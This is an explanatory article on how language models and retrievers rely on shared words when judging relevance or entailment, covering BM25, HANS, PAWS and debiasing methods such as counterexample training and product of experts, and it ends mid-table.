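# Lexical Overlap Shortcuts and the Reliability of Relevance Judgments in Language Models

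## What a relevance judgment is and how shared words can mislead it

A relevance judgment is a decision, given as a score or a label, on whether a piece of text helps to answer a query. Search engines made these judgments long before language models existed. Language models now make many of them too, often to choose the text that another language model will work from. The easiest cue is whether the text and the query share words. This cue is usually right, so a model that relies on it can do well on ordinary tests. But the model fails when a text repeats the words of a question without answering it, or answers the question in other words.

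In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, a standard account of keyword search, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) define relevance by the user's information need, meaning what the person wants to find out. They describe the query as only a representation of that need, "not necessarily very good or very complete". TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a more practical test. A document is relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use information from it, however small the useful part (TREC, *Data*, 2000).

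Later TREC collections have four grades: irrelevant, related, highly relevant and perfectly relevant. To get yes-or-no labels, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of counting "related" as irrelevant. A passage that is on topic but does not meet the searcher's need is therefore labelled irrelevant, even though it may well contain every word of the query.

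### Five points at which a system judges relevance

An assistant that answers employees' questions from a company's documents probably uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages for a language model before it answers. The retriever makes the first relevance judgment. *LLM2IR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the retriever scans the whole collection and cuts millions of documents down to a few hundred or thousand candidates. Its judgments are rough because it has to work quickly.

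A re-ranker then reorders the candidates. It is slower than the retriever because it processes the query and each passage together, whereas the retriever typically compares representations it has computed separately. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains that systems add this step because a fast retriever's similarity scores are a coarse proxy for relevance, and some of the top candidates will be only loosely connected to the question.

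The best few passages go into the context (the input text) of the model that writes the answer. This model also judges relevance, but it usually outputs no score, so its judgment shows only in which passages it uses. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, measured how much harm bad passages do. They gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, 500 questions with passages from an early neural retriever. With one useful passage, the model got 43.2% of the answers exactly right. Adding nine useless passages cut that to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on where the useful one was placed. With only useless passages, the model got 8.0% right, well below the 23.6% it got with no passages at all. Current models may cope better with useless passages.

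The fourth judge, the relevance grader, is a language model that works outside the search pipeline. Developers need relevance labels to find out whether their search works, but human assessors are slow and expensive, so a grader often assigns the labels instead. Meng and colleagues distinguish re-rankers from graders by their output. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, a re-ranker outputs any real number $f(q,d)$, while a yes-or-no grader outputs 0 or 1. Applying a threshold to the re-ranker's score turns it into a yes-or-no grade. When Meng and colleagues used eight re-rankers as graders, the re-rankers matched or beat an established grader built on GPT-4o in roughly 40% to 50% of the comparisons. This is decent evidence that ranking and grading are the same task with different output formats.

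The fifth point is agent memory, a store of facts from earlier sessions that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) draws on when it handles a new request. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, list much the same search methods for memory as for documents, including keyword matching, vector search and hybrids of the two. In their account, memory differs because the system must also decide what to store, when to update it and when to delete it. Many systems condense a conversation into short facts, worded before anyone knows what the later request will be, so a fact and the request can easily share no words.

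### Counting shared words

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. There are several ways to compute it. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of unique words in the two texts, $|A|$ the number of words in $A$, $A \cap B$ the words that occur in both and $A \cup B$ the words that occur in at least one. The overlap coefficient divides the shared words by the unique words of the shorter text:

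$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Jaccard similarity divides them by all the unique words of the two texts together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap coefficient and Jaccard similarity both run from 0 to 1, but they can differ a lot for a short query and a long passage. The overlap coefficient reaches 1 as soon as the passage contains every query word, whatever else is in it, while Jaccard similarity falls as the passage gets longer.

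Suppose someone types the query "can dogs eat grapes", and the collection holds three short passages of nine words each.

| Passage | Answers the query? | Shared words | Overlap coefficient | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney passage: "Dogs must never eat grapes, which damage their kidneys." | Yes | dogs, eat, grapes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Vineyard passage: "Dogs can guard vineyards from birds that eat grapes." | No | can, dogs, eat, grapes | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
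| Canine passage: "Vine fruit, fresh or dried, is poisonous to canines." | Yes | none | 0/4 = 0 | 0/13 = 0 |

Both measures rank the vineyard passage first. It is a false match, a text that does not help answer the query but is judged relevant because they share words. The canine passage is a missed match, a text that is needed but is judged irrelevant because it shares few or no words with the query.

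A false match from the retriever reaches the re-ranker and the answering model as a distractor, a text that looks relevant but does not contain what is needed. Either stage may still reject it. A match the retriever misses is harder to recover, because the later stages never receive the passage.

Refining the word count helps only a little. If we ignore function words such as "can", the kidney and vineyard passages tie, because each contains "dogs", "eat" and "grapes". They differ in who eats the grapes, which a set of words does not record.

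### BM25 and cosine similarity

BM25, the standard keyword-matching score, weights shared words by rarity and corrects for text length. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give the version that the widely used search library Lucene computes. With the algebra simplified, it reads:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{n_w+0.5}\times\frac{t_w}{t_w+k_1 L_d},\qquad L_d=(1-b)+b\,\frac{\ell_d}{\bar{\ell}}$$

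The sum runs over the words $w$ of the query $q$. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, and $t_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$. The factor $L_d$ corrects for length, using the document's length in words, $\ell_d$, and the average length in the collection, $\bar{\ell}$. Meng and colleagues set the constants $k_1$ and $b$ to 0.9 and 0.4, the defaults of a common research toolkit.

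The logarithm is the rarity weight, which is close to zero for a word that nearly every document contains and large for a word that only a few contain. The fraction after it grows as a word is repeated, but the growth levels off. In a document of average length, with $k_1 = 0.9$, one occurrence of a word gives 0.53, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92, so writing "grapes" ten times less than doubles its contribution. The constant $b$ sets how much a long document is penalized for its length, from no penalty at 0 to the full correction at 1.

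In an invented collection of 1,000 nine-word passages that includes these three, "can" occurs in 400 passages, "eat" in 60, "dogs" in 50 and "grapes" in 5. With natural logarithms, the rarity weights are 0.92, 2.81, 2.99 and 5.20. The vineyard passage scores 6.27 and the kidney passage 5.79. The vineyard passage still leads, but by only 8%, compared with almost 50% under Jaccard similarity, because its extra shared word is common. The canine passage scores 0 and is not ranked. Robertson and Zaragoza point out that a search system need not compute a score for a document without query words, which they count as a virtue because it makes search fast. But it also means the system misses every relevant document that shares no words with the query.

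Embeddings are the usual remedy. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a text, and a dense retriever ranks texts by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

The bold letters are the query and document embeddings. The dot product $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and $\|\mathbf{q}\|$ is the length of $\mathbf{q}$. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that the measure compares only the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. The formula doesn't use the words themselves, so "canines" can in principle lie close to "dogs". Whether it does, and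 whether the vineyard passage lies further away, depends on what the embedding model learned in training.

### Why training rewards the cue

People who write about dogs and grapes usually use the words "dogs" and "grapes". Robertson and Zaragoza rely on this when they derive BM25, assuming that query words are in general positively correlated with relevance. They also assume that all other words are uncorrelated with relevance, because they have no evidence about them. They call the first assumption reasonable and say it turns out to be a good one.

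Yang and colleagues recently used a language model to expand each document with likely search terms and each query with words that a good source would probably contain. The system dropped terms that were too common to be useful, then ran a single BM25 search. On average over ten standard retrieval test sets, it beat the dense retrievers in the comparison. This result supports matching on well-chosen words, but it is weaker evidence for matching on the user's original words, because the language model had already fixed much of the vocabulary mismatch.

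A model in training learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) uses a common method for training embeddings. Each training example has a query, one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. Each document gets the weight $e^{\cos/0.05}$, where cos is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the relevant document's share of the total weight. With one irrelevant document and equal cosines, the loss is 0.69. If the relevant document's cosine reaches 0.8 and the other's stays at 0.6, the loss drops to 0.02, which leaves training almost nothing to correct.

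The loss does not depend on how the model produced that gap. Many of the irrelevant documents are answers to other queries in the same training batch, and most of those share so few words with the query that word overlap is enough to identify them as irrelevant. The recipe also includes "hard negatives", irrelevant documents that resemble relevant ones, and word overlap can fail on these.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) supplied the standard term for this, "shortcut", in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does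 very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes move. The lexical overlap shortcut is the counterpart for text, in which a model treats shared words as proof that two texts are related in meaning or that one answers the other.

### How a diagnostic set exposes a shortcut

An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut that works on most of its items. If shared words point to the right answer nine times in ten, a model that uses nothing else scores 90%. Researchers therefore build diagnostic sets, in which a model that uses a given shortcut must fail on a known part of the items. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents such a set for inference between sentences. Every item in a diagnostic set can have high word overlap, with shared words pointing to the right answer in half the items and the wrong answer in the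 rest.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) introduced the HEUR score, which is the accuracy on the first half minus the accuracy on the second. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | HEUR | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only shared words | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% |
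| Leans on shared words | 95% | 25% | 70 | 60% |
| Mostly ignores them | 88% | 84% | 4 | 86% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

HEUR distinguishes the pure shortcut user from the random guesser, which overall accuracy cannot do. But the random guesser also has the best HEUR in the table, so the score means little without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

A high HEUR score can also have other causes. The items on which the shortcut fails may be harder. And if every item has high overlap, a model that answers "relevant" to everything gets a HEUR of 100 without using overlap. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would reveal this, so it is worth reporting alongside HEUR.

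A test set made only of high-overlap items can detect false matches but not missed ones. Detecting missed matches requires relevant texts that avoid the query's words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, built both kinds of test for relevance graders. For the query "do goldfish grow", one of their sentences answers the question in entirely different words, saying that orange cyprinids "continue to increase in size". Another only mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together. They placed each sentence at the start of passages that human assessors and models had both labelled irrelevant, then had the models grade the passages again. A grader that judges by meaning should raise its label when the first sentence is added and keep it unchanged when the second is added.

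## Sentence inference: the HANS test

HANS, the diagnostic set that McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, tests a simpler decision than relevance. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Otherwise, the hypothesis either contradicts the premise or is neutral, meaning that the premise leaves it open. As in a relevance judgment, the model compares two texts, and shared words are a cue for "yes". Single sentences are also easier to control than passages, because an experimenter can change who did what to whom and keep almost all the words.

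HANS stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI (natural language inference) Systems. McCoy and colleagues designed it to catch models that use any of three rules of thumb.

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
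| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested, because every clause in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. A model that only checks for shared words will therefore fail on all three kinds of items, while one that only checks for complete clauses will fail just on the constituent items.

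### How the items were built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A template is a pair of sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. To keep the heuristics separate, they made sure that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap items is an unbroken run of words from the premise and that no hypothesis in the subsequence items is a complete constituent of the premise.

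Some controls in HANS rule out other explanations for a failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs around it, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. When a template depends on a verb taking a particular construction, the verb appears in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI, the tested models' training set. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in these items. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

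People find HANS harder than ordinary inference items. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample, but crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, scoring 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. Someone using the heuristics would do far better on the entailment items.

### Why the training data favors the heuristics

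MNLI has 392,702 training pairs from several genres of English. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share of pairs on which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The counts are nested too, so the 2,158 include the 1,274. Even the 261 contradicting pairs may teach a model little, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a dropped negation signals contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs out of almost 393,000 as evidence against the heuristic.

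McCoy and colleagues attribute the models' failures more to their training data than to their design. BERT, the strongest model they tested, had done well on grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object, yet it failed completely on HANS items that swap the two. It apparently had the information, but training on MNLI had not led it to use this information for inference. Retraining on HANS-like examples removed most of the failures, which fits this explanation.

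They also conjectured that other crowdsourced inference datasets would reward the same heuristics. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, shows that the cue also exists outside MNLI. It tested a rule that uses only Jaccard similarity, assigning entailment to the pairs with the highest overlap, contradiction to the middle and neutral to the lowest. This rule reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 57% before filtering and 40% on a filtered "hard" set.

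### The 2019 results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one processed the words in sequence, one received a grammatical parse of each sentence, and the fourth was BERT, which was already pretrained on a large body of text. All four scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI test items. On HANS, they nearly always answered "entailment", so their accuracy was almost perfect on items where the heuristics give the right answer and mostly under 10% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%.

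BERT did best on the overlap items, but its accuracy still averaged only 16% across the five templates where the rule fails. Its HEUR score, the gap in accuracy between items where the rule holds and items where it fails, was nearly 80. BERT got 39% on conjunctions, such as judging that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A conditional sentence entails neither of its clauses, but BERT was right only about half the time for the clause after "if" and never for the other clause.

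The exact figures depend on the training run. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 9.5% on the overlap items where the rule fails, which is far below chance even with a spread of about 10 points either way.

### Language models that are prompted

A prompted language model gets instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, but no further training on MNLI, so it might avoid the habits that models learn from MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested this with Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. They ran eight models on these items and on ordinary MNLI items with balanced labels. In the table below, each pair of figures gives accuracy where the heuristic is right, then where it fails.

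| Model | Examples in prompt | Ordinary items | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 85.6% | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | None | 76.2% | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 49.4% | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | None | 57.7% | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
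| LLaMA2-70B | Three | 57.8% | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Three | 35.6% | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the overlap items where the rule fails, so rearranged words did not mislead it. It scored lower, 73.5%, on the subsequence items, where the premise contains the hypothesis word for word. Gemini-Pro had the same weakness more severely. This kind of error is more worrying for relevance judgments, because a passage can easily contain the exact phrase someone searched for without answering the question.

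LLaMA2-70B's score on the overlap items fell from 40.7% to 3.6% when the prompt included three MNLI examples. A general bias towards answering "entailment" could explain the drop, and the ordinary items help to check for one. They have three labels in equal numbers, so a constant answer would score 33%. LLaMA2-70B scored 57.8% on them, so it did distinguish between ordinary pairs but lost that ability on HANS. The overlap shortcut explains this well, although HANS sentences also differ from ordinary ones in other ways. ChatGLM3-6B scored almost the same on HANS, but its 35.6% on ordinary items suggests that it was answering "entailment" on nearly every item.

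Mistral-7B had the opposite bias. It scored 96.2% on the half of the items where the overlap rule fails but only 53.9% on the other half, so the high score is not good evidence of careful reading. Yuan and colleagues found that it also answered "neutral" too often on ordinary items.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model scored 70.2% on HANS with two examples in the prompt. Choosing both examples from the same class raised the score to 73%. Adding more examples and shifting the threshold between the two answers raised it to 78.6%. The model's weights did not change, so part of the original error came from a bias toward one label.

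In Shortcut Suite, larger models were not reliably better at avoiding the shortcut. On constituent items where the rule fails, LLaMA3-70B scored 11.1% and LLaMA3-8B scored 40.1%, both with no examples in the prompt. By contrast, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar found that larger fine-tuned models relied less on the shortcut than smaller ones.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Yuan and colleagues concluded that asking a model to reason step by step before answering notably reduces its reliance on shortcuts. Their HANS results only partly support this. They tested eight models on three heuristics, which gives 24 comparisons on items where the heuristic fails. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised accuracy in 11 comparisons, lowered it in 12 and made no difference in one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on the constituent items but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the subsequence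 items.

Some of the gains also disappear when accuracy is averaged over items where the rule fails and items where it is right. With reasoning, LLaMA2-13B rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on constituent items where the rule fails, one of the largest improvements in the study. But it fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on those where the rule is right, so its average stayed at about 48%. The model no longer answered "entailment" almost always, but it was no better at telling the two kinds of items apart.

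The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger when the prompt contains examples, where it raised accuracy in 16 of the 24 comparisons. LLaMA2-70B's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 66.2% on the overlap items where the rule fails, and the model still scored 78.2% on those where the rule is right.

One of Gemini-Pro's answers shows how reasoning can fail. The premise was that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended the bankers. In its written analysis, the model treated the hypothesis as a restatement of the premise and concluded that it was entailed. The extra steps could not help because they started from this misreading.

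Models trained to reason at length may do better than the 2024 models that were only told to reason. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, where a model that loses track of the grammar can fall back on what is plausible. At the sixth level of complexity, reasoning raised a Claude model's score on hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. The shortcut in this test is plausibility rather than word overlap, but the test, like HANS, requires models to work out who did what to whom.

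### Adding a graph of the meaning

If shared words mislead a model, one possible remedy is to give it the meaning in another form. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. They used software to turn each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph that shows the main event and who played which part in it, which should make a subject-object swap obvious.

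| Input to GPT-4o | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 82% | 91% |
| Sentences and graphs | 87% | 75% |
| Graphs only | 70% | 68% |

Adding graphs to the sentences improved results on HANS but made them much worse on MNLI. Min and colleagues attribute both effects to the graphs making GPT-4o answer "no" more often. It did so 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI. The graphs exaggerate differences in wording, even between sentences that mean much the same. For instance, one sentence says that everything you're looking for is available in a shopping mall and another says that everything can be found there, but their graphs have a similarity of only 27.7 out of 100.

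GPT-4o gained about 1,500 items on HANS, so most of its extra "no" answers there must have been correct. This is because it had been accepting too many near-identical sentences. On MNLI, where it had not been accepting too many, most of the extra "no" answers were wrong. A model can therefore improve by five points on HANS while getting worse at inference overall.

### Newer models and possible leakage

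Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave models eight examples from another inference dataset and tested them on samples of up to 500 HANS items. GPT-4o scored 88.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 86.9%. These scores are averages over both halves of HANS, so they don't show which half had more errors. GPT-4o scored only 65.2% on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with scrambled word order mean the same thing, compared with 83.7% on ordinary question pairs.

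Small models can still fail HANS altogether. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model from 2025, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Strengthening the parts of the network that handle certain long-distance grammatical links raised its score only to 54.9%.

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports some much higher scores. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 51.2% and 99.6% on HANS, depending on how it was tuned. The tuning data came partly from HANS, so the top scores show that a model can learn the HANS patterns but are weak evidence that it would avoid the shortcut elsewhere. There appear to be no published HANS results for the leading models of 2026. Judging by GPT-4's results, they probably handle the plain word-order items easily, but it is less clear how well they handle the subsequence items.

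HANS has been public since 2019, so it may also have been in models' original training data. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of two models they had built for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in HANS items. They found few or none. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search did not cover GPT-4 or Gemini. Many HANS sentences are also shorter than eight words, so the search could miss a copy with a different layout.

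The pattern of errors is better evidence against leakage. A model that had memorized the answers should do well on the items for all three heuristics, yet GPT-4 scored 26 points lower on the subsequence items than on the overlap items. I expect leakage would inflate some scores, but it cannot easily explain these errors.

### How far template sentences generalize

HANS has only 30 sentence patterns and a small vocabulary, so a model can do well by learning the patterns. The Megatron-Turing experiments showed signs of this. Accuracy rose with more examples when the prompt could include the test item's grammatical construction, and fell when the experimenters excluded it. A good score on HANS is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, at least for a model that has seen similar sentences.

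Evidence from outside the HANS templates also suggests, though less clearly, that word overlap affects models' inferences. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do better on inference pairs involving metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. Accuracy also varied with sentence length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap.

HANS also does not measure how often the shortcut causes errors in practice. The heuristics fail on half of its items, but on only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, so the shortcut may cause few errors on ordinary sentence pairs. Search is different because every passage a keyword retriever returns shares words with the query, and many of these passages do not answer it.

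## Retraining sentence-pair models to ignore shared words

Since so few of MNLI's training pairs contradict the overlap rule, an obvious fix is to add more that do. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs, equal to about 8% of the original training set, from the thirty HANS templates. None of the new pairs was identical to a HANS item. They then retrained all four of their models on MNLI plus these pairs.

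After retraining, BERT and the model that processes words in sequence got nearly every item right in both halves of HANS. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Retraining worked less well for the model that ignores word order. It reached only 26% on the overlap items where the rule fails, because it cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". Its MNLI accuracy also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

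### Do counterexamples help with new kinds of sentence?

To find out whether the models had merely memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each of which left six of the thirty templates out of the training data and tested the model on those six. Averaging BERT's results over all the templates gives these figures:

| Templates | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and the other HANS templates |
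|---|---|---|
| The heuristic fails (15) | 12% | 56% |
| The heuristic is right (15) | 98% | 73% |
| All 30 | 55% | 64% |

BERT's accuracy rose sharply on items where the heuristics fail, but it fell by more than half as much on items where they are right. The results also varied a lot between templates. BERT got 100% on subject-object swaps it had not trained on, but 0% on whichever kind of passive sentence the training data left out. In one kind, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". In the other, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, giving every passive premise the label of the kind it had trained on.

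McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from another dataset, a type of sentence that HANS does not contain. In one example, BERT had to decide whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails "the dog is not more nasty than the cat." On short sentences where the overlap rule fails, the added training pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. They attribute the smaller gain to most HANS sentences being short.

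### PAWS: paraphrases and scrambled words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applied the same idea to paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but mean different things. The usual training set, Quora Question Pairs, has about 400,000 pairs of real questions. Only about 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

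To get more counterexamples, Zhang and colleagues used software to label each word in a sentence by its part of speech and to mark the names of people, places and organizations. They then used a language model to rearrange words of the same type within each sentence into a new order that still sounded natural. This turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable result.

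Swapping words mostly produces pairs with different meanings, so the paraphrases were made another way. Wikipedia sentences were translated into German and back, and the results were kept if they had nearly the same words as the original, often in a different order. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs.

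BERT trained on Quora pairs scored 90.5% on Quora and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, it scored 85.0% on PAWS and still 90.5% on Quora. A simple model that mostly ignores word order went from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS, so once again counterexamples helped only a model that could represent the difference. About 70% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are not paraphrases, so a model could score about 70% by always answering "no". Only BERT and one other of the six models beat 70% after the extra training.

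The gain partly carried over to another kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, scoring it by the area under its precision-recall curve (higher is better, up to 100). On the Wikipedia pairs, the model scored 46.0 without any PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora part and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia part. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Quora gave a similar result. In each direction, the model got a bit more than half of the gain it got from training on the same part it was tested on. However, both parts contain the same kinds of rearrangement, so this is an easier test than the new constructions in McCoy and colleagues' experiments.

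### Machine-written pairs and overlap filters

Language models now generate much of the data used to train other models. If the overlap rule gives the right answer more often on generated pairs than on MNLI, training on those pairs could strengthen the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than BERT. They trained one copy on MNLI to generate new sentence pairs, then used those pairs to train other copies that had already been trained on between zero and 391,722 MNLI pairs.

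They expected scores to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. This clearly happened for only one of the six starting points, the copy that had trained on 20,000 pairs. The copy that had trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, additional real MNLI data raised HANS scores more than synthetic data did, or lowered them less.

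Their word counts help explain why the damage was limited. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 3.9% of the synthetic entailment pairs, compared with 1.6% of the real ones. But complete overlap was also about twice as common under the other two labels in the synthetic data. Entailment therefore accounted for 92% of the pairs with complete overlap in the synthetic data and 90% in the real data, so overlap predicted entailment only slightly more reliably in the synthetic data.

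Zhang and Pavlick also selected a deliberately biased synthetic set in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on this set drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS overlap items that are not entailments. Synthetic data can therefore do serious harm, so it is worth counting how often overlap coincides with each label before training on it.

Another option is to filter out pairs that a shortcut can solve. *SEA-NLI* did this for a test set written mostly by GPT-5.2, which was prompted to avoid high word overlap between a premise and the hypothesis it entails. Two classifiers then tried to solve each pair. One used only word counts, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, a strong inference model. GPT-5.2 rewrote any pair that either classifier got right. Only 2.07% of the 23,712 pairs passed the first round, and three more rounds each added 0.8% to 1.3%.

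The filter weakened the cue, since a rule that uses only overlap scored lower on the filtered pairs. But the filter also removed every pair that DeBERTa-v3 solved by understanding the sentences, so a low score on the remaining pairs partly reflects how the set was chosen. *SEA-NLI* used the filter to build a test, so it doesn't show whether training on filtered data would help. Removing high-overlap entailment pairs from a training set would make the overlap rule less useful, but wouldn't give the model examples of high overlap without entailment.

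### Product of experts

Counterexamples can be expensive to produce, and a model may just learn their patterns. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, kept the training data as it was and changed how the model learns from it. They first trained a small model that saw only the shortcut. For MNLI, its inputs included whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, what share of its words the premise contains, and how close the remaining words are in meaning. They then trained the main model together with this shortcut model, multiplying their probabilities:

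$$\hat{p}(c)=\frac{p(c)\,b(c)}{\sum_k p(k)\,b(k)}$$

Here $p(c)$ is the main model's probability for label $c$, $b(c)$ is the shortcut model's, and the sum runs over all labels $k$. Training adjusts only the main model but calculates the loss from the combined probability $\hat{p}$. At test time the main model is used alone. This method is called a product of experts.

Suppose that 80% of the training pairs with complete overlap are entailments, 10% are neutral and 10% are contradictions, and that the shortcut model has learned exactly these probabilities. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of one third. Each training step raises the main model's score for the right label in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that label. For an entailment pair with complete overlap, the combined probability is 0.8, which leaves 0.2. For a neutral pair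 with complete overlap, it is 0.1, which leaves 0.9, so this counterexample to the shortcut has 4.5 times as much influence as the entailment pair. In standard training, without the shortcut model, the figure would be 0.67 for both pairs, and they would have the same influence.

The same numbers show why training does not push the main model to learn the shortcut. The table gives the average loss over these pairs, where lower is better.

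| Main model's probabilities (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Loss in standard training | Loss in product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (copies the shortcut) | 0.64 | 0.86 |

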